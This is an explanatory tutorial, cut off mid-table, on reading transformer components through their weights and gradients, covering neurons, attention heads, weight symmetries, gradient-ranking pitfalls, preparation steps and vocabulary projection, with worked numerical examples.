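# Reading the weights and gradients of a neural network's components

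## What the weights and gradients of a network are

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Its output depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network does well on its examples. The weights come without labels, and a current language model has billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such a network computes internally. Most of its methods run the network on many inputs and record what happens. Others examine the weights directly or calculate how training would change them.

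Researchers usually read weights and gradients one component at a time. A component is any part of a network that researchers can study on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a weight matrix or a piece of one. A reading is a claim about what a component does, drawn from its weights or gradients, such as "this neuron raises the score of the word *Obama*". Making a reading doesn't change the model. Researchers also switch components off during a run (ablation) or edit their weights, but these interventions matter to a reading only as tests of it. If the neuron raises the score of *Obama*, removing its contribution should lower that score.

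### Weights, activations, loss and gradient

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of weights. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by the matrix gives a new vector, and each entry of the new vector is a weighted sum of the old entries. For a single row $w = (2, -1)$ and the input $x = (3, 1)$, the weighted sum is $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. A neuron then passes its sum through a nonlinear function. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 5. For the input $(1, 4)$, the same weights give a sum of $-2$ and an activation of 0.

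The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. Language models predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. For the one-neuron example, a squared error is easier to follow. If the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - y)^2$, an activation of $a = 5$ and a target of $y = 4$ give a loss of 0.5.

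A gradient is a list of slopes. The parameter gradient holds, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed put. In the example it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (a - y)\,x = 1 \cdot (3, 1) = (3, 1).$$

Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.01 raises the activation to 5.03 and the loss to about 0.53, an increase of roughly $3 \times 0.01$. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a step of size 0.01 gives $w = (1.97, -1.01)$ and a loss of 0.405. This change to the weights is called the update. One can calculate a gradient without making an update, so gradients can be used to read a model as well as to train it.

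The activation gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation, which here is $a - y = 1$. One can also differentiate any number the network outputs, such as the score of a particular token, instead of the loss.

Gradients are easy to misread in two ways, which the same small network illustrates. First, a zero gradient doesn't mean that a weight is unimportant. On the input $(1, 4)$, the ReLU outputs zero and a small nudge leaves it there, so both weights have zero gradient even though they mattered a good deal on the earlier input. Second, a gradient is only reliable for small changes. On the earlier input, extrapolating from the activation gradient suggests that changing the activation from 5 to 0 would lower the loss by 5, to an impossible $-4.5$, but the loss actually rises to 8.

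### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of decomposing them, which rewrites the architecture in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret but slower to run. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the notation to every component. The formulas below use column vectors instead of the *Primer*'s row vectors, so the matrix products are in the opposite order.

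The model first turns each token into a vector by looking up its column in the embedding matrix $W_E$. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At any depth, it is just the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

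A normalisation step rescales the stream before a block reads it. Below, $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalised stream at position $i$. The scale differs from input to input, which every formula here leaves implicit in $\hat{x}_i$.

An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$, head $h$ adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, \hat{x}_j, \qquad A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\hat{x}_i^{\top} W^h_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

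The QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ scores how well each earlier position matches the current one. This formula leaves out how the model marks word order, which varies between models. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The OV matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. If two positions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the head adds 0.9 times the OV output of the first and 0.1 times that of the second.

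The model file stores the four thin matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ rather than either product, because multiplying them out would waste computation. The software also stacks the results of all heads and applies one large output matrix to the stack. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector independently, so researchers can study each head separately. A head's internal dimension is often 64 or 128, so the head reads and writes only a small part of the stream.

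An MLP neuron works at one position and moves nothing between positions. In older transformers it has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, and it adds $g(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x})\, w_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is ReLU or a smoother relative. Most current models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which adds

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot \hat{x})\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x})}_{\text{activation}}\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \operatorname{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

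Shazeer introduced the design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A gated layer needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. The average loss on held-out text still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). In their code, the three matrices are usually named the gate, up and down projections. A neuron's output vector is one column of the down projection. Shone and Dunlap stress in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that this vector is fixed and only the activation that multiplies it changes.

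The gate lets a SwiGLU neuron subtract its output vector as well as add it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. With a gate sum of 3 and an input sum of 2, the activation is about 5.7. With an input sum of $-2$ instead, it is about $-5.7$. Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative numbers, so a gate sum of $-1$ with an input sum of 2 gives an activation of about $-0.54$. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) highlights both effects and a symmetry: reversing the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together does not change the neuron's behaviour. The sign of an output vector is therefore hard to interpret without the sign of the activation.

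After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, the logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Leaving aside the final normalisation,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, x^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,(\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{neurons}} (\text{activation})\; W_U\, w_{\text{out}},$$

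where $x^0$ is the embedding of the current token. Every component has its own direct term. The $x^0$ term passes through no layer at all and depends only on the product $W_U W_E$, a table with a score for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps with plain word pairs, such as *Barack* followed by *Obama*. Components also act indirectly, by changing what later layers read, and the direct terms leave that out.

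### Four things that are easy to confuse

Many papers call the shares $A_{ij}$ "attention weights", although the model computes them for each input and does not store them. Ferrando and colleagues use that phrase within a few lines of "learnable weight matrices", which are weights in the ordinary sense. "Attention pattern" is a less ambiguous name for the shares.

| | What it is | What one needs to get it | Does it change with the input? |
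|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The numbers that training left in the model file | The file | No |
| Attention pattern | The share of attention each position gives to each earlier one | The model and an input | Yes |
| Activations | The values that neurons and other parts take during a run | The model and an input | Yes |
| Gradients | Slopes of a loss, or of a chosen output, with respect to weights or activations | The model, an input, and a loss or chosen output | Yes, and with the target as well |

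An attention pattern is strictly a kind of activation, but it has its own row because people often mistake it for an explanation of what the head did. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose OV output has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a token whose OV output has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5.

Parameter gradients cause a different confusion, because the gradient of a matrix has the same shape as the matrix and can be analyzed in the same way. But the gradient depends on the examples used to compute it as well as on the model. In the one-neuron network above, changing the target from 4 to 6 changes the gradient from $(3, 1)$ to $(-3, -1)$, even though the weights and the input stay the same. Averaging over many examples makes the gradient more stable, but it still depends on which examples are used.

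### Why people read weights

A stored weight applies to every input the model receives, while an activation describes only the input that produced it. Suppose a neuron responds to cooking vocabulary and to one product code, but the code appears in none of the million sentences sampled to study it. The recorded activations would show only the response to cooking vocabulary. The weights behind the other response would still be in the file, though someone would have to recognise them. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make this case for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, in *From Weights to Concepts*. Earlier explanations of CLIP's attention heads came from running large image collections through the model, so they took on any biases in those collections. Reading a head's OV matrix requires no images, but the matrix does not show where the head will attend in a given picture.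 More generally, weights alone do not reveal which inputs occur in practice or how strongly a component responds to them.

Researchers began reading weights by printing them as pictures. In a vision model, the first layer's filters (small patches of weights that the network slides across an image) connect directly to the red, green and blue of the pixels, so researchers could print them as tiny images. Deeper weights connect neurons to other neurons, and a picture of them means little until one knows what the neurons at both ends respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied these deeper weights in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found, for example, that a neuron which detects curves draws on cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, through positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve. They then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based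 on their explanation of how it worked, and it behaved much like the trained one. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described the techniques, compared weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and found it surprising how rarely anyone looked at weights beyond the first layer. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues published a framework for language models. They dealt mainly with toy transformers that had one or two layers and no MLP neurons, and reported much less progress with MLPs.

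### Polysemantic components and superposition

A component is easiest to read when it does one thing, but many appear to do several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a component polysemantic if it responds to, or contributes to, several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between them harder to read. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight connecting them stands for 25 possible relations, which one cannot consider separately.

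A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and recover them. When the concepts were often present together, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other, but it could keep all five when each concept was rare.

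Five concepts can be represented by five arrows in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and $-0.81$ along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the active concept, at 0.69. When two concepts that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19, and the inactive concept between them reads 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then set both active concepts to zero and leave only the inactive one. The arrangement therefore works only if non-neighbouring concepts are rarely active together.

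This sort of packing would be useful in transformers because their neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Such overlap can also leave interference weights, which are connections that do nothing useful for the model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines them in small networks. Researchers disagree about how far any of this describes the neurons of large models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated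 concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

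## Choosing a component and preparing its weights

The first step in reading a network is to choose how large a piece to read at once. The usual options are a whole layer, an attention head, an MLP neuron, or a direction inside a weight matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each of the 32 layers has 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. A layer is rarely a helpful unit because one description would have to cover everything its heads and neurons do.

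Heads and neurons are natural units because the architecture keeps them separate. Each head has its own softmax, and each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own sum. Suppose two ReLU neurons have sums of 1 and $-1$, so their activations are 1 and 0. Rotating the pair of sums by 45 degrees gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives 1 and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0. The calculation therefore depends on the choice of axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls the neurons a privileged basis for this reason. The residual stream has no such axes. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, you could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same output. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, although quirks of training sometimes give one a special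 role.

A direction inside a matrix is a weighted mixture of its rows or columns. It can isolate something that no single head or neuron does, but a matrix has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. That rule can come from linear algebra or from training a second model to split up the weights.

The choice of component also depends on the question. Only attention heads move information between positions, so one has to study them to learn how a name got from the beginning of a sentence to the end. Neurons are better for learning what the model adds once the name is there, provided that single neurons can be understood.

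### Whether single neurons are usable units

Until recently, most evidence suggested that individual neurons were hard to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons (1.7%). Gurnee and colleagues found more mixed results in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to recognise over 100 properties of text from as few neurons as possible. In early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, and only a combination of several neurons could identify a phrase like "social security". In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text was Python code.

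Cammarata is much more optimistic about current models. He treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles", because a gated neuron can do different things with each. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron, for the *Titanic*, appeared to have unrelated jobs because the measuring tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

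Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts, set the rest to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the loss by only 2.9%.

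They also wrote descriptions of neurons and tested them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, rarely looks like random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so the descriptions are most useful for those. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

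The 2.9% result comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed to keep about 20 times as many.

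| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also looks less striking when the shared expert is included, because the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. Expert neurons also look selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of this selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router.

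None of these counts measures meaning. A neuron that is active on one token in a thousand, half the time for cooking and half for tax law, is very sparse but has two unrelated jobs. A neuron that is active on every word of French has one simple job, yet it is dense in a French book. So we can't use the rising counts to refute Cammarata's 90%, or the 2.9% result to establish it. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% directly. The counts do show the size of the task. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had one clear job, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 would involve all of them.

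The texts that researchers use also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that this research aims to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that has one function in ordinary web text could have another in these texts.

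Single neurons can also be too small a unit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together in Llama-3.1-8B. One group has six neurons in six different layers and, after "an", raises the scores of words that start with a vowel. They measured its effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, so a researcher who read one of them correctly and then tested it alone would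 probably conclude that the reading was wrong.

Such groups are far from a complete account, as they explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give another reason to start from neurons. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into concepts. A single neuron is therefore a sensible first unit in a current model, especially for its strong activations. If removing it has no effect, a group is the next thing to try.

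### Which features of the weights are arbitrary

Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and training produces one of them partly by chance. If a reading would change between two such sets, it describes which set training happened to produce rather than the function the network computes.

The simplest case is a ReLU neuron. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying the neuron's input weights by 10 and its output weights by 0.1 doesn't change what it contributes. If the neuron has a bias (a constant added to its sum), that must be multiplied by 10 too, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) specifies. The table shows this rescaling for the neuron from the previous section, with input $(3, 1)$, target 4 and an added output weight $v$, which makes the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(va - 4)^2$.

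| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights $w$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(20, -10)$ |
| Output weight $v$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Activation $a$ | 5 | 50 |
| Output $va$ | 5 | 5 |
| Length of $w$ | 2.24 | 22.4 |
| Gradient for $w$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(0.3, 0.1)$ |
| Gradient for $v$ | 5 | 50 |
| Length of $w$ times length of $v$ | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Length of $w$ times length of its gradient | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Ranking neurons by the length of their input weights would give the rescaled neuron a score ten times higher, even though its effect on the network is the same. The rescaling also changes the activation gradient from 1 to 0.1, but the products in the last two rows stay the same.

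The two versions also stop being equivalent as soon as training continues, because gradient descent does not preserve this symmetry, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes. After one step of size 0.01, the original neuron outputs 4.66 on the same input, while the rescaled one outputs $-20$ because its output weight has fallen from 0.1 to $-0.4$.

This exact symmetry holds only for ReLU or a similar function. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother version of ReLU that turns 1 into 0.84 and 10 into about 10, so multiplying the input by 10 and dividing the output by 10 would give 1 instead of 0.84. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is proportional to the input sum $w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x}$, so multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by any nonzero factor and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by the same factor leaves the neuron's output unchanged, but the scale of $w_{\text{gate}}$ is fixed.

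The factor can be $-1$, which gives the joint sign flip mentioned earlier. Take a gate sum of 3, an input sum of 2 and an output vector of $(1, -2)$. The activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds $(5.7, -11.4)$. Reversing $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the activation to $-5.7$ and the output vector to $(-1, 2)$, but the neuron still adds $(5.7, -11.4)$. Someone who read only the output vector would reach opposite conclusions about the two versions. Shone and Dunlap found a real neuron that raises the score of "John" by subtracting its output vector. The sign of the gate is not arbitrary, since a gate sum of $-3$ nearly closes the gate. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) therefore sort a neuron's activity into four combinations of gate sign and input sign, which sometimes have quite different functions.

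Inside an attention head there is more freedom. The head uses its queries $q = W_Q \hat{x}_i$ and keys $k = W_K \hat{x}_j$ only through their dot product. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_K$ by $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ by $M^{-\top} W_Q$ leaves every attention score unchanged, because

$$(M^{-\top} W_Q)^{\top} (M W_K) = W_Q^{\top} M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K.$$

Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, a query of $(2, 1)$ and a key of $(3, 1)$. The score, before dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is $6 + 1 = 7$. With $M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, the query becomes $(2, -1)$ and the key becomes $(4, 1)$. The score is still $8 - 1 = 7$, but the second dimension now appears to oppose the match instead of supporting it. $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be transformed in a similar way without changing the head's output.

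Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which remove most of this freedom from the queries and keys. They group a head's dimensions into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the distance between the two tokens, at a different speed for each pair. In the example, if the distance turns the key by 90 degrees, the original score becomes $(2, 1) \cdot (-1, 3) = 1$, but the altered version gives $(2, -1) \cdot (-1, 4) = -6$, so the two versions no longer compute the same thing. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proved that, outside exceptional cases, the only freedom left in the queries and keys is to rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. A pair is therefore a meaningful part of a head, since all of its content rotates at one speed, but a single dimension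 within it is not. The rotations don't apply to $W_V$ and $W_O$, which keep their full freedom.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads with their own queries share one set of keys and values. Any change to the shared matrices must therefore work for every head in the group, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes for rotations of the values. The numbering of heads and neurons is arbitrary in all of these models.

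### How much this affects gradients

For the ReLU neuron above, multiplying the input weights by $c$ and dividing the output weight by $c$ gives the two gradients a combined length of $\sqrt{10/c^2 + 25c^2}$, which is never below 5.62 but has no upper limit. If every component's gradient can be inflated this way, the components can be ranked by gradient length in any order. Kim (2026) proved this in *Same Function, Different Gradients* for attention heads and SwiGLU neurons, provided that each one can be rescaled independently and has nonzero gradients.

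Kim then rescaled heads in trained models to measure the effect, and checked that the predictions stayed the same. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, typically only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. The effect was largest in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients, choosing them once with the original weights and once with the rescaled ones. The two lists differed by four heads. Accuracy was 50.92%, about as good as guessing, after removing the heads on the original list, and 94.84% after removing those on the list from the rescaled weights.

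These rescalings were deliberate, and models as released are much better balanced. Kim checked eight public models and could balance their paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Even Kim's mildest rescalings led to accuracy gaps of up to 18 points on some tasks, though the gap was under one point on film reviews. Ordinary software can also introduce larger imbalances, because some tools rescale paired weights before compressing a model to lower precision. A gradient ranking computed on a compressed copy may therefore differ from one computed on the original.

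Kim found three measures that picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. The first multiplies the length of each weight matrix by the length of its gradient, as in the last row of the table. The second rescales each pair of matrices to equal length before taking gradients. The third removes each head and measures the effect on the output. A consistent ranking is not necessarily useful, and removing the heads that a balanced ranking puts last can still reduce accuracy.

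### Preparing the weights

The following steps remove most of the arbitrary features, and their order matters.

**Fold in the normalisation gains.** Besides rescaling the stream, the normalisation step before each block multiplies every coordinate by a stored number called a gain, which is the same for every input. For RMSNorm, the version in most current models, the gain vector $\gamma$ can move into the weights that read the stream:

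$$w \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\operatorname{rms}(x)}\right) = (w \odot \gamma) \cdot \frac{x}{\operatorname{rms}(x)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\operatorname{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$. With input weights of $(1, 2)$ and gains of $(4, 0.5)$, the folded weights are $(4, 1)$. If an earlier neuron has the output vector $(1, -1)$, its dot product with the stored weights is $-1$ and with the folded weights it is 3. Skipping this step can therefore make an excitatory connection look inhibitory.

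The same operation applies to $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and to the unembedding matrix with the gain of the final normalisation. Model files differ in how they store gains. Gemma's store the gain minus 1, so folding in the stored numbers directly gives the wrong weights. Gradients also need converting after folding. In this example, a gradient of $(1, 1)$ for the folded weights corresponds to $(4, 0.5)$ for the stored ones.

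**Centring the weights helps if the model uses LayerNorm.** This older form of normalisation, found in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates before rescaling. Anything that a component adds equally to every coordinate therefore has no effect, so one can subtract the average from each output vector. Suppose two neurons have output vectors $(11, 9, 10)$ and $(9, 11, 10)$. Their cosine similarity, which runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is 0.99. After centring, the vectors are $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$, with a similarity of $-1$. In a LayerNorm model, the neurons therefore push the stream in opposite directions, which is hard to see from the raw weights. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so in a model that uses it the two vectors really are similar, and centring would wrongly make them look opposed.

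Input weights can be centred in the same way, but only after folding in the gains. Centring the folded weights $(4, 1)$ gives $(1.5, -1.5)$, whereas centring the original weights $(1, 2)$ before applying the gains incorrectly gives $(-2, 0.25)$.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ allows a different kind of centring that works with any type of normalisation. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, so one can subtract the mean row of $W_U$ from each of its rows, which correspond to tokens. Without this step, a component that raises every token's logit by about the same amount can seem to promote whichever token one checks.

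**Multiply paired matrices together.** The OV matrix $W_O W_V$ stays the same under every change of basis inside the head, and so does the QK matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Someone who reads $W_V$ alone may find a row with very large weights and take it for the head's main function, when a different basis would spread it over many rows. The products are large, but one seldom has to write them out in full. The overall size of an OV matrix, for instance, needs only two small matrices with as many rows as the head has dimensions:

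$$\lVert W_O W_V \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W_O^{\top} W_O \, W_V W_V^{\top}\right).$$

For a SwiGLU neuron, the corresponding quantity is the length of $w_{\text{in}}$ times the length of $w_{\text{out}}$. By convention, one can flip neurons where necessary to make $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{gate}}$ positive, but one still needs activations to know which sign occurs in practice.

With rotary position embeddings, a head has a different QK matrix for each distance $\Delta$ between tokens, $W_Q^{\top} R(\Delta) W_K$, where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation. The plain product describes only a distance of zero. Treating it as the whole story can make a head that always looks at the previous token seem to be matching content. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turned the difference into a score for how strongly a head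 can respond to position:

$$\rho = \operatorname*{average}_{\Delta = 1, 2, 4, \ldots} \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top} \left(R(\Delta) - I\right) W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert_F^2}.$$

Bento compared this score with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. In four models, the rank correlation was between $-0.55$ and $-0.74$, so induction heads tended to have low scores. A low score helps narrow the search for induction heads but doesn't identify them. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were spread over the lowest 30% of scores, which is about 300 heads.

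Some recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalise each query and key inside the head. The learned gains from this normalisation must be folded in between the query and key matrices, and the product then gives the attention scores only up to a positive factor that varies with the input.

Even after these steps, some values can't be compared directly across layers or models. If the residual stream is ten times longer at layer 40 than at layer 4, normalisation shrinks a given output vector ten times more at layer 40, so vectors of equal length can have different effects at the two layers. Cosine similarities depend on the number of dimensions. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about ±0.04 in a stream of 512 dimensions and ±0.016 in one of 4,096, so a value of 0.05 is unremarkable in the smaller model and fairly unusual in the larger one. Neuron numbers don't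 correspond between models that started from different random weights, although a fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original model's numbering. Gradients are comparable only if they come from the same loss and the same examples, with the weights in the same form.

A final check is to run the prepared model and the original on a few inputs and compare their outputs. Folding, centring and any flips or rescalings should leave the output unchanged apart from rounding. Kim made this comparison before looking at any gradients. In the worst case, a layer of GPT-2-large, rounding changed the top prediction for 0.05% of tokens. A much larger difference usually means that a gain went into the wrong matrix or that someone centred an RMSNorm model.

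## Reading a neuron or an attention head through the vocabulary

Even after preparation, a neuron's output vector is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers can relate it to tokens through vocabulary projection, which multiplies a weight vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ or the embedding matrix $W_E$. Each row of $W_U$ and each column of $W_E$ corresponds to one token, so the product gives a score for each token. This requires only one matrix multiplication and no input text, so it is a natural first step.

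### Projecting a neuron

For a neuron with output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, the scores are

$$z = W_U\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the amount that the neuron adds directly to one token's logit when its activation is 1, ignoring the final normalisation. One then sorts the tokens by these values and reads perhaps twenty from each end. Geva and colleagues showed that such lists are often meaningful for output vectors. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to all of a transformer's weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, working mainly with GPT-2 medium.

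A toy model has a three-dimensional residual stream, four tokens, and a neuron with the output vector $(1, 0.5, 1)$. The score for *tea* is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.5 + 0 \cdot 1 = 2.5$. The last two columns of the table show the model's predictions if nothing else favours any token.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score | Probability at activation 1 | Probability at activation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
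| tea | $(2, 1, 0)$ | 2.5 | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| coffee | $(2, -1, 0)$ | 1.5 | 26.2% | 1.0% |
| Monday | $(-2, 0, 1)$ | −1 | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Friday | $(-2, 0, -1)$ | −3 | 0.3% | 86.9% |

The two drinks are at the top of the list, so this is a neuron for hot drinks if its activation is usually positive. If its activation is usually negative, every score changes sign and the neuron mainly promotes *Friday*.

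The input weights help settle which it is. A gated neuron has two input vectors, which we can project onto the token embeddings by calculating $W_E^{\top} w_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_E^{\top} w_{\text{in}}$. Suppose the toy model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 and Gemma do, and that $w_{\text{gate}} = (-1, 0, 1)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = (0.5, 0, 0)$. The figures below leave out normalisation, which here would shrink every sum by the same factor.

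| Current token | Gate sum | Input sum | Activation | Effect on the logit of *Friday* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | −2 | 1 | −0.24 | +0.7 |
| coffee | −2 | 1 | −0.24 | +0.7 |
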